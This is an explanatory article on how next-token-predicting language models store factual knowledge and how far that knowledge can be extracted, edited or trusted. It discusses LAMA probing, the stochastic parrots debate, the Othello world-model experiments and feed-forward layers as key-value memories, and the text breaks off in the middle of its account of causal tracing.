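# Language models as next-token predictors: what this implies for how they store knowledge and how far it can be controlled

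## What is a next-token predictor, and what is said to follow from being one?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. The large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks that acquire most of their abilities by learning to predict what comes next in an enormous body of writing, given the text so far. Nobody enters facts into such a model by hand, but after enough training it correctly completes "The capital of France is" and many less familiar sentences, so something in it functions as knowledge. Researchers have argued since about 2019 over what kind of knowledge this is and how far anyone can find it, correct it or rely on it.

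A common argument holds that if a machine only predicts the next word, its knowledge is a by-product of word statistics, spread over billions of numbers that no one can read. On this view, people cannot reliably extract the knowledge or change it cleanly, and they cannot trust the answers because each one is a matter of probability. The argument contains several different claims, and judging them requires some understanding of how language models work.

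### Predicting the next token

The unit that a model reads and writes is the token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. BERT, a Google model of 2018 that played a large part in the early debate, has about 30,000. Given the tokens so far, a next-token predictor computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of those before it:

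$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_{t=1}^{N}p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

During training, the loss measures how badly the model predicted. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

The French composer Adolphe Adam died in Paris. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) lists the log probabilities that BERT gave to possible last words for the sentence "Adolphe Adam died in Paris": −0.5 for Paris, −3.5 for London and −3.6 for Vienna, or about 61%, 3% and 2.7%. (BERT fills in a blank anywhere in a sentence instead of continuing a text, but the arithmetic is the same.) The loss is the log probability of the word in the training text with its sign reversed, so it is 0.5 if that word is "Paris" and 3.5 if it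 is "London". Training works out, for every adjustable number in the network, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves each number a small step that way. A step that raised Paris to 70% would lower the loss for "Paris" to 0.36.

Suppose that a model, given the text "Adolphe Adam", assigns 5% to "died", then 60% to "in", then 61% to "Paris". The product of these probabilities is 1.8%. The three losses are 3.0, 0.5 and 0.5, and their sum, 4.0, is minus the logarithm of that product. Three quarters of the loss comes from "died", even though the model has made no mistake there, because a sentence about a composer can continue in many ways. The loss does not measure factual accuracy separately, since it is calculated the same way for an unexpected choice of words as for an unexpected city. If the training text falsely said "London", training would push the model towards "London".

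### Inside the network

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training. BERT-large has 340 million of them, and current models have many billions. The weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a text, and it computes new ones for every text.

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions. When the network processes the "in" of "Adolphe Adam died in", for example, attention can bring over what earlier layers computed at "Adam" and at "died". In a next-token predictor, attention uses only the current token and those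 before it, whereas BERT's attention covers the words on both sides of the blank. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately and adds its result to the vector there. Some researchers regard the feed-forward layers as the model's memory for facts. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which the softmax function turns into probabilities that add up to one.

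Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a large body of text using the loss described above. The result is a base model, which continues any text in the same manner. If the text is a question, the model may well continue with more questions, as in an exam paper. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin by training it on good answers in example conversations, with the same next-token loss. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates whole answers, people or programs score them, and training raises the probability of the tokens that led to high scores. The model is then no longer being trained to predict the next token of an existing document. Many models also learn at this stage to generate working text, called "thinking", before the final answer. "Next-token predictor" is still an accurate description of how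 a finished assistant runs, since it produces one token after another, but next-token prediction is only part of the training that shaped its probabilities.

### Sampling and temperature

The network's output is a list of probabilities, and a separate step has to pick a token from it. This step is sampling. The program adds the chosen token to the text, runs the network again, and continues until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how closely the choice follows the top of the list. With scores $z_i$ and temperature $T$, the probability of token $i$ is

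$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At temperature 1 the sampler uses the model's own probabilities, which for Adolphe Adam put Paris ahead of London by 20 to 1. At temperature 2 the odds shrink to about 4.5 to 1, and at 0.5 they grow to about 400 to 1. At temperature 0, by convention, the program always takes the most probable token, which practitioners call greedy sampling.

Lowering the temperature makes answers repeat more often. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) measured how often models gave the same output for the same input. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1.5, the rate for the model Mistral Large fell from 0.973 to 0.828 on one task and from 0.911 to 0.611 on another.

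A language model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Petroni and colleagues tested BERT on "JDK is developed by", where JDK is a kit for Java programmers and the correct answer is Oracle. BERT gave IBM a probability of about 14%, Intel 10% and Microsoft 8%, and Oracle was not in its top five. Greedy sampling would return IBM every time, while sampling at temperature 1 would return a variety of mostly wrong answers. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT ranked Rome first and Florence, the correct answer, second, with nearly equal probabilities of about 17%. Sampling at temperature 1 would be right about one time in six, and greedy sampling would never be right.

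For this reason, some researchers prefer to keep the variation and use it. *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes temperature-0 output as "highly predictable though not necessarily accurate". In its experiments, the model graded each answer several times at a temperature of 0.7. With repeated grading, a score of 14 ± 2 deserves more confidence than one of 14 ± 5, though it may still be wrong. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a related warning from the statistical literature that a lower temperature may turn variation between repetitions, which averaging removes, into variation between questions or into bias, neither of which repetition removes.

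Even at temperature 0, identical requests can return different texts. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, traced the cause to arithmetic. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch, which depends on traffic, affects the order in which the chip adds. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digits can change which one is chosen, and all the text after it can then differ.

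To see how much this matters in practice, the lab gave a large Qwen model, whose weights anyone can download, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are true. When the lab replaced the arithmetic routines with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout.

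The repair slows the model down. In the lab's trial with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. *GYROval* puts the loss of throughput at roughly a third and adds that commercial services still do not guarantee identical output. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, found that some reasoning models do not accept temperature 0. Still, the leftover variation comes from how companies run their servers, and next-token prediction does not require it.

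### A model beside a database

The argument about extraction and change usually involves an implicit comparison with a database. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (Safavi and Koutra, 2021) defines a knowledge base as a set of triples, each made of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Adolphe Adam, place of death, Paris). Wikidata, the public sister project of Wikipedia, is a knowledge base of this kind. Five ordinary operations show how such a store differs from parametric knowledge, which is what a model can state from its weights alone.

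| Operation | Database of triples | Language model, weights only |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | A query returns the stored object, or reports that there is no entry | A prompt yields a probability for every token; the wording affects the result, and no empty field marks a missing fact |
| List | One query returns every stored triple about a subject | The model can write a list, with no guarantee that it is complete or that each item is true |
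| Correct | An editor overwrites one field | There is no labelled field; someone must alter weights that also serve other purposes |
| Delete | An editor removes the triple | Someone must alter weights, and then show that no prompt brings the fact back |
| Give the source | A further field can hold the reference | The weights keep no record of which document taught what; a citation is more generated text |

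The database does better on every row, but it has drawbacks that the rows leave out. Safavi and Koutra point out that people must design its schema, the list of permitted kinds of entity and relation, and that such stores are expensive to maintain and often highly incomplete as a result. A database can answer only questions that its schema covers, written in a query language that it accepts. Somebody also has to fill it. Filling it from text takes a chain of programs to find the names, work out what each name refers to and recognise the relation, and errors accumulate along the chain. A language model takes in the text directly and accepts a question in any words. The two can also be combined through retrieval, in which a system fetches documents and gives them to the model along with the question.

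### How the debate began

Petroni and colleagues, at Facebook AI Research and University College London, asked in 2019 whether a language model could replace a database of facts. Their test, LAMA (for "LAnguage Model Analysis"), turned facts into sentences with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___". A model counted as knowing a fact if it ranked the right word first among about 21,000 candidates. The largest part of the test used about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, covering 41 relations. The researchers compared the models with a program that extracts facts from text. They made its task much easier by giving it the sentences known to express the facts and an oracle that matched the names in them.

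BERT-large, with no training for the task, ranked the right word first for 32.3% of the Wikidata facts, compared with 33.8% for the assisted extraction program. It scored 74.5% on relations where each subject has one object and each object one subject, as with countries and capitals, but only 24.3% where many subjects go with many objects. The paper presented these figures as a lower bound, because a better-worded sentence sometimes produced the right answer when the standard one had not.

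In the same results, a baseline that always gave the most frequent answer for each relation scored 22.0%. The two models in the study that predicted the next token, fairseq-fconv and Transformer-XL, scored lower, at 8.9% and 18.3%, though both had learned from about 100 million words and BERT from 3.3 billion.

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built a second test to examine this weakness. It covered the same 41 relations, but every possible answer occurred equally often, so favouring common answers no longer raised the score. BERT's score fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. The five answers it gave most often for each relation still made up more than half of its predictions, although the five most frequent correct answers now covered under 8% of the questions. Scores also depended on the wording of the prompt in ways that had little to do with its meaning. When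 the question was where someone had worked, "x was born in y" scored 40% and "x used to work in y" scored 11%. Cao and colleagues called the process "guided guessing", which describes much of BERT's output but not all of it. A fixed guess for each relation would have scored under 2% on the second test, so BERT still needed information about the particular subjects to reach 16.5%.

These results come from small models that are now obsolete. The longest-lasting objection, which did not depend on scores, came from Bender and Koller (2020). In *Climbing towards NLU*, they argued that a model trained only to predict strings cannot learn meaning, however much text it processes, because it receives only form, the marks on the page. They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke. Their examples of overclaiming included Petroni and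 colleagues' phrase about models that "recall factual knowledge".

Bender and Koller's best-known illustration has two English speakers, A and B, on separate desert islands connected by a telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the line and answers in B's place. It can manage small talk, but when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can only repeat phrases that followed similar messages in the past. When A faces a bear with only a few sticks and asks for help, the octopus has no useful answer. Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" They also describe a model trained on every Java program on the code-sharing site GitHub, but on no inputs or outputs. It has nothing from which to learn what running a program does.

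The bear example was a poor forecast of what models would fail to say, since any current assistant will offer usable advice. The argument of principle still stands because it was not only about fluent replies, but Bender and Koller themselves limited its scope. They exempted systems that train on more than strings, such as reading-comprehension data in which people have marked how one passage relates to another. They also conceded that the public Java code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs and so supply some of the missing information. Post-training on scored answers arguably falls outside the strict argument too, and the difference between a bare predictor and the system around it later became central to the computer scientist Murray Shanahan's analysis. More important for the question of knowledge, Bender and Koller warned against confusing communicative intent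 with truth about the world, since speakers can be mistaken or can lie. An encyclopedia has no intents of its own and can still be right about where a composer died. Models' lack of meaning in this sense therefore doesn't settle how many facts they hold or how often they state them correctly.

The popular version of the argument draws more on a later paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which repeated the claim that the training data is only form and gave the position its slogan, "stochastic parrots". It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. In *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* (2026), Bender still defended the phrase as one of several attempts to make vivid what the models do when people use them to synthesize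 text.

### Three claims

This history gave rise to an argument that makes three separate claims: knowledge in a model's weights is hard to extract, it is hard to change, and the model's outputs are unreliable because they are statistical. None of these claims implies the others. A printed encyclopedia, for example, is easy to consult and hard to change, but neither property determines whether it is accurate.

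The claim about extraction rests on results like those of Cao and colleagues, where a small change in wording determined whether the right answer appeared. The claim conflates getting a model to state a fact when asked with finding the fact inside the network without asking. The LAMA results already suggested a gap between what a model states and what its probabilities contain. BERT ranked the right word first for about a third of the Wikidata facts, but in its top ten for around 60%.

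One early source of the claim about change is a remark about cost. Bender, Gebru and colleagues judged that even large corporations probably could not afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with changing language and social norms, though a shorter round of further training on carefully chosen data might help. Retraining a whole model to correct a single fact, such as a date of birth, is expensive. A narrower test of the claim is whether someone can change that fact so that the model gives the new version even when the question is worded differently, and its unrelated answers stay the same. Deletion has to meet a stricter standard, because the fact must not come back by some other route.

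The claim about reliability depends on what "statistical" means. It can refer to the random draw that selects each token. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), which makes an argument related to Bender and Koller's, uses it in this sense: at any temperature above zero, a model can answer the same question inconsistently on different occasions, with no difference in context to explain it. That is correct, but an operator can remove this randomness by always taking the top token and fixing the order of the additions in the model's calculations, and BERT would still wrongly name IBM as the developer of the JDK. "Statistical" can also mean that the probabilities themselves come from patterns in text. Errors from this source remain at every sampler setting, and whether they are inevitable depends on how the model learns from text.

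## Does the training objective settle what a model can know?

People who call a language model "statistical" may mean that it learned from the frequencies of words in text, that its output is a probability distribution, or that it holds only surface correlations, a record of which words tend to appear near each other. The first two are true of every language model. The popular argument depends on the third, which is a much stronger claim and does not follow from the first two.

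The training loss scores a language model's predictions, not the calculation behind them. A program that outputs probabilities can contain physics, as when a weather service announces a 70% chance of rain after running equations for the movement of air many times from slightly different starting points. Learning from data alone can also produce a physical law. A student who hangs weights on a spring and fits a line to the measured lengths finds that the stretch is proportional to the load. Another student might just keep the table of measurements. The table and the law agree on every weight the students tried but differ on other weights, and two language models with the same loss can differ in the same way.

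### What a prompt asks

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) argues that a person who prompts a model with "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is, in an important sense, asking which words are likely to come next given the distribution of words in public text, even though they seem to be asking about the Moon. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to both questions. The model also completes "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", and a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring with "the Shire". It does the same kind of calculation each time, although the answer about Armstrong is true of the world, the one about Frodo is true in a novel, and "little star" comes from a nursery rhyme.

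Shanahan's main distinction is between the bare model, which only gives probabilities for the next token, and the system around it. Besides sampling, a chatbot needs a program to alternate the user's text with the model's and, in the systems of 2022, to put a hidden script before the question to make a helpful answer the likely continuation. Shanahan held that a bare model doesn't "really" know that Burundi is south of Rwanda, because knowing which word tends to follow a phrase is different from knowing a fact of geography. He thought belief requires the ability to revise what one says in light of evidence from a shared world.

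He accepted, however, that a model "encodes" or "stores" knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, which is all that parametric knowledge requires. His argument therefore gives no reason to expect a model's facts to be few, wrong or hard to retrieve.

Many readers took Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* to mean that a chatbot is just a next-token predictor and so cannot have beliefs. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, replied that engineers do build these models using next-token prediction, but that reducing the models to it "sells LLMs short". Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejected the reductive reading. He wrote that his concern was when the word "belief" is appropriate, and that it becomes more appropriate as a system gains images, web search, the ability to run code, or a body. He thinks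 talk of belief ordinarily belongs in situations like checking whether a particular pot is full of water and reporting back, which a simple chatbot cannot do.

The 2022 paper claims in one sentence that a bare model's internal mechanisms, whatever they are, cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth of the sequences it predicts. This is correct if sensitivity means checking words against the world, because a bare model has nothing to check them against. But sensitivity could also mean that the model's activations differ between true and false statements. Whether they do is an empirical question, which researchers can test with probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations.

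### Knowledge without influence

Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, accepts that chatbots have knowledge in this encyclopedic sense but denies that they act on it. His main example is chess. A chatbot will recite the rules perfectly, including ones many amateurs have never heard of, then play reasonably well and suddenly make an illegal move. He attributes the recital to patterns in texts about rules and the moves to patterns in records of games, with no mechanism connecting them. He considers this missing connection the root cause of hallucination, and claims that more training will hide it without removing it.

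Illegal moves alone cannot prove this, since people who know a rule also break it by mistake. Broersen replies that a person confronted with the contradiction will give reasons and then change either the behaviour or the belief, whereas a chatbot apologises because it was trained to.

Broersen uses a thought experiment to support the stronger claim that the fault is built in. Suppose someone trains a model on chess books that state the rules wrongly but print only legal games. The model would learn to state false rules while making legal moves, and nothing in its training would register a conflict. Broersen concludes that token prediction contains no link between knowledge and behaviour. He argues that the two agree in today's chatbots only because the people who wrote the training text mostly follow the rules they describe.

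The thought experiment shows that next-token prediction does not force a link between stated knowledge and behaviour, but it leaves open whether training on ordinary text produces one. In ordinary chess writing the stated rules and the printed games agree, so a single internal representation of the rules could improve predictions of both. In Broersen's rigged library, the same representation would make predictions worse. His claim that a chatbot's stated knowledge is "never" the basis for its behaviour is too strong. Everything a chatbot writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next token, so rules it has just recited are available to it when it chooses a move. Broersen concedes in a footnote that instructions in a hidden prompt do guide behaviour. To find out what happens inside a trained model, researchers have to change a piece of its internal information and see whether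 its behaviour changes.

### The Othello experiments

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, which flips the trapped disc to the player's colour. The researchers gave each of the 60 playable squares a token and trained the network to predict the next token in a list. The lists did not include the board, the disc colours or the rules. Yet whether a move is legal depends on the colours of the discs, which change throughout the game.

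The researchers trained one version of the network on about 110,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. They then measured how often the network's top choice was illegal, and tested whether a probe could read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activations.

| Error rate | Untrained network | Championship games | Random legal games |
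|---|---|---|---|
| Top predicted move is illegal | 93.29% | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Linear probe misreads a square (best layer) | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear probe misreads a square (best layer) | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Memorizing whole games cannot explain why the network's moves are legal. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without the games that began with it, a quarter of all possible games. On games it had not seen, this network's error rate was 0.02%.

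A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers altered the activations partway through the calculation until the probe's output showed a board with one disc flipped, then let the calculation continue. The predicted moves changed to match the altered board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats this as confirmation that the representation has a causal role.

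The linear probes had done poorly because researchers trained them to label each disc as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported that the network instead records each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move. With those labels, a linear readout works, and simple vector arithmetic on the activations is enough to control the network's moves. This coding is efficient because the rules are the same for both players. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

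The Othello network was trained only to predict the next token, yet it holds more than surface correlations. We therefore can't infer from this training objective alone that a model holds only surface correlations. Othello is an easy case, though, with exact rules, a small world and millions of games without errors, so the result does not show how much of this kind of structure a model extracts from ordinary writing.

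Anthropic reported in 2025 that one of its Claude models, when writing rhyming verse, chooses a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it. The model still outputs one token at a time, but the calculation behind a token can involve words that come several tokens later. Next-token training does not always produce this ability. In a talk at the 2026 ICLR conference, *The Creative Limits of Next-token Prediction*, Raghunathan described small artificial tasks that require planning far ahead. Models trained to predict one token failed at these tasks, while models trained to predict several at once did well.

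### Orbits without gravity

A model can also predict very well without learning the law behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with the motion of planets. Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits accurately in the 17th century, and Newton later explained them by a force that also explained much else. The researchers trained a transformer on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted their paths well, even in systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further on a small set of examples in which the right output was the force on the planet. A model that had organised its knowledge around Newton's mechanics should have needed few examples, but this one predicted forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they found nonsensical laws of gravity,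 which differed between slices of the data.

Their general method, the inductive bias probe, examines what a model generalises to when it has little to go on. In the simplest version, the researchers choose a supposed set of underlying states, such as Othello boards, and label each state 0 or 1 at random. They train the model on a few labelled examples, see how it labels the rest, and repeat this with new random labels. Writing $\phi(x)$ for the state that a sequence $x$ leads to and $\hat m_D(x)$ for the model's label after training on the dataset $D$, they measure

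$$\text{R-IB}=\Pr[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)=\phi(x')]$$

$$\text{D-IB}=\Pr[\hat m_D(x)\neq\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')]$$

R-IB is high if the model gives the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same board. D-IB is high if the model tends to give different labels to different boards. Both matter, because a model that gave every sequence the same label would have a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero.

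In Othello, Vafa and colleagues found that models grouped positions more by which next moves were legal, which is what the original training rewarded, than by the board itself. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, because Li and colleagues showed that a network computes the board when predicting its next move, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network uses the board when it has to learn something new.

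The same consideration may explain why the model did not learn gravity. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed a regular path around its sun, and Kepler's geometry was enough to predict it. Calculating forces would have improved the predictions little or not at all. This explanation is a conjecture. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that the failure persisted with 20 billion tokens of training data and describes the reason as unclear.

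These results give reason to doubt that a model will work out consequences that nobody has written down. They matter less for facts such as a composer's place of death, which a model can't derive from a general law and can only have learned from text.

### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, is associated with an argument that long answers must fail however much a model knows. Suppose that each token has a 1% chance of being an error from which the answer cannot recover, and that the chances are independent. An answer of 500 tokens is then free of such errors with probability

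$$0.99^{500}\approx 0.0066,$$

or about 0.7%. The arithmetic is right, and its result depends heavily on the rate. If the moves in the Othello experiments were independent, an error rate of 5.17% would leave about 4% of 60-move games entirely legal, and a rate of 0.01% would leave 99.4%. Both networks had the same training objective.

The assumption that errors are independent matters just as much. At an error rate of 1% per token, ten 500-token answers contain fifty errors on average, or five each. If all fifty fall in one answer, on a subject the model has learned almost nothing about, the other nine contain none. Factual errors are likely to cluster like this, since most tokens in a sentence carry no fact and a model that lacks one fact about an obscure person probably lacks others.

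The argument also depends on errors being "irrecoverable". Suppose instead that each token has a 1% chance of taking the answer off track, and that once it is off track, each further token has a 10% chance of bringing it back, for instance by starting a correction. After a few dozen tokens, the probability of being on track levels off at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, however long the answer becomes. Whether a real model recovers is an empirical question. It may instead build on its mistake, since the mistake is now part of the text it continues.

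If a model's next-token probabilities exactly matched those of the training text, repeated sampling would produce whole documents with the right frequencies, by the product rule. Real models match only approximately, and small errors could add up until the documents no longer resemble real ones. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that whenever a test of limited complexity can tell a model's next $k$ tokens from real text, the model's next-token loss can be lowered. It builds on a 1982 result by the computer scientist Andrew Yao, which turns any test that distinguishes a sequence of bits from random ones into a method of predicting the next bit. Training on single tokens can therefore reduce errors that such a test detects over many tokens. The theorem does not guarantee that a particular training run removes these errors, and text that resembles its source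 will repeat the source's falsehoods.

### When training scores whole answers

The argument from the objective also overlooks the reinforcement learning in post-training, which adjusts the weights to raise the average score $R(y)$ of the answers $y$ that the model writes. Developers often subtract a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the probabilities $p_0$ that the model had before. The best possible result under that penalty has a simple form:

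$$p^*(y)\propto p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

BERT's missing answer about the maker of the JDK illustrates this effect. Suppose a model gives Oracle a probability of 1%, Oracle scores 1 and every other answer 0, and $\beta$ is 0.2. The formula multiplies Oracle's weight by $e^5$, about 148, and its probability rises to 60%. The same training can do little for an answer that starts at 0.001%. Under the formula, its probability would reach only 0.15%. In practice, the model would write that answer about once in 100,000 attempts, so training would rarely have a correct answer to reward.

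In 2022, Shanahan considered training on human ratings and judged that it changed his account very little. In his example, "Boris Frump is a", where Frump is a controversial politician, might be equally likely to lead to a compliment or an insult before such training. Afterwards the likely continuation is "well-known politician", because the model is now being asked which likely words the raters would approve of. The factor $p_0$ in the formula supports his view, since the earlier probabilities still shape the result. But the score can also come from a program that runs the model's code and checks whether it passes the tests. Training then favours code that works, even where most similar code on the internet does not.

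Broersen argues that training on ratings makes his disconnect worse, because the ratings and the texts come from different sources and the corrections typically reach only the last layers or an added filter. But the standard method starts from the pretrained model and can change any of its weights, including those that store what it learned from text. Scoring whole answers also matters for compounding errors, because when an answer takes a wrong step, retracts it and ends correctly, the tokens of the retraction are rewarded too.

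### What text leaves out

There is a limit that follows from predicting text, and it applies even to a perfect predictor. Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, starts from the observation that what people write depends on the preceding words and also on circumstances $z$ outside the text, such as the facts of the moment, the writer's purpose or the task in hand. A model that sees only the text $x$ can at best learn an average over those circumstances, which Corielli calls the marginal text-only law:

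$$p_{\text{marg}}(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t})=\int p_{\text{full}}(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t},z)\,p(z\mid x_{\le t})\,dz$$

His example is a source that emits zeros and ones and is in one of two hidden states. In one state the symbols strictly alternate, and in the other each symbol is chosen by a fair coin toss. Suppose the symbols so far happen to alternate, so an ideal predictor gives the alternating state a probability of 90%. It then gives a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × ½, or 95%, that the next symbol will alternate. If the source is in fact in the coin-toss state, the correct probability is 50%, so the prediction is badly overconfident even though the predictor used the information it had correctly.

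Changing the temperature cannot supply the missing information. A temperature of 2 would lower the 95% to 81%, which is closer to the truth if the source is a coin toss. If the source alternates, the same change raises the rate of wrong symbols from 5% to 19%.

An outside signal can help the predictor identify the hidden state. Corielli models a retrieved document, the output of a tool or a human check as a signal that reports this state correctly with probability $\gamma$. A report of "coin" makes that state the more probable one only if $\gamma$ is greater than the 90% that the predictor had given to the wrong, alternating state. At $\gamma$ = 0.8 the alternating state keeps a probability of 69%, and at 0.95 it falls to 32%. Only a perfect signal reduces it to zero. This threshold applies to a single report. Two independent reports with a reliability of 0.8 reduce the alternating state's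 probability to 36%, by the same rule of probability.

How much this matters depends on the question. Where a composer died does not change between conversations, so a model can learn it from text that records it. Whether Shanahan's pot is full of water right now depends almost entirely on $z$, and older text cannot settle it. Corielli adds that any remedy requires the model to have learned to treat the outside signal as evidence. Otherwise, even a document that would settle the question for a statistician has no effect on the model, because it has not learned how such documents bear on what comes next.

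## Where in the network are facts kept?

Since 2020, researchers have studied how widely a model's factual knowledge is spread across its weights, mostly by altering parts of the computation and checking whether the answer changes. They have identified the layers and the position in the text where much of the recall happens, but they have not found weights that serve only one fact.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

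Most of this research concerns the feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights. A feed-forward layer takes the vector at one position and multiplies it by a first weight matrix, which produces a longer list of numbers. It sets the negative numbers to zero, or applies some similar function, and then multiplies the list by a second matrix to get back to the original length. Each number in the longer list is the activation of one neuron. Written as a sum over neurons, the layer computes

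$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot a_i)\,b_i$$

where $x$ is the incoming vector, $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights of neuron $i$ in the first and second matrix, and $f$ is the function that removes negative numbers. The product $x\cdot a_i$ is large when $x$ points in the same direction as $a_i$. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, interpreted this as a memory. In their account, $a_i$ is a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and $b_i$ is a value that the layer adds in proportion to the response.

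"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" tested the idea on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons in each feed-forward layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, the researchers collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. A neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to passages about television shows.

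Geva and colleagues converted each value into probabilities for the words in the vocabulary, much as the network does with its final vector. In the upper layers, a value's top word matched the word that followed its neuron's strongest trigger text up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance. The values carry information about the next word, but a single neuron rarely determines the prediction. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from that of every individual neuron.

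### Two facts in one matrix

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the whole second matrix as a memory. Here, the key is the full list of neuron activations that the layer computes when the model has just read a subject's name. Multiplying this key by the matrix gives a value, a vector that shifts the prediction towards something the model has learned about the subject. Engineers have studied this kind of memory, called a linear associative memory, since the 1970s.

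A memory with only two neurons is enough to show how this works. Let the key $k_1=(1,0)$ represent Adolphe Adam and $k_2=(0.6,0.8)$ represent Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, the composer born in Florence. Let the value $v_1=(1,0)$ shift the prediction towards "Paris" and $v_2=(0,1)$ shift it towards "Florence". The following matrix stores both facts:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\\0&1.25\end{pmatrix}$$

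The two look-ups are

$$Wk_1=\begin{pmatrix}1\times1-0.75\times0\\0\times1+1.25\times0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Wk_2=\begin{pmatrix}1\times0.6-0.75\times0.8\\0\times0.6+1.25\times0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both are correct, but the facts share weights. The keys overlap (their dot product is 0.6, where unrelated keys would give 0), so the first neuron is active for both composers. For Conti, it contributes an incorrect push of 0.6 towards "Paris", which the −0.75 in the second column cancels. If someone changes the 1 at the top left to 0 to delete the fact about Adam, the look-up for Adam returns (0, 0), as intended, but the look-up for Conti changes from (0, 1) to (−0.6, 1).

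Unlike a database, the memory returns a value even for a subject it has never stored. A third composer with the key (0.8, 0.6) gets the value (0.35, 0.75), which pushes mostly towards "Florence". Real layers have thousands of neurons, so they have much more room for keys that barely overlap, but the same arithmetic applies.

### Tracing an answer back

To find out where recall happens in a real model, Meng and colleagues developed a method called causal tracing. One of their prompts was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They ran the model normally and saved all its activations. They then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model lost information about what the sentence was about and usually gave a wrong answer. Finally, they repeated the noisy run many times. Each time they put back one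 saved activation, at one token and one layer, and let the calculation continue. If "Seattle" became probable again, that activation carried information needed for the answer. The indirect effect measures how much it helped:

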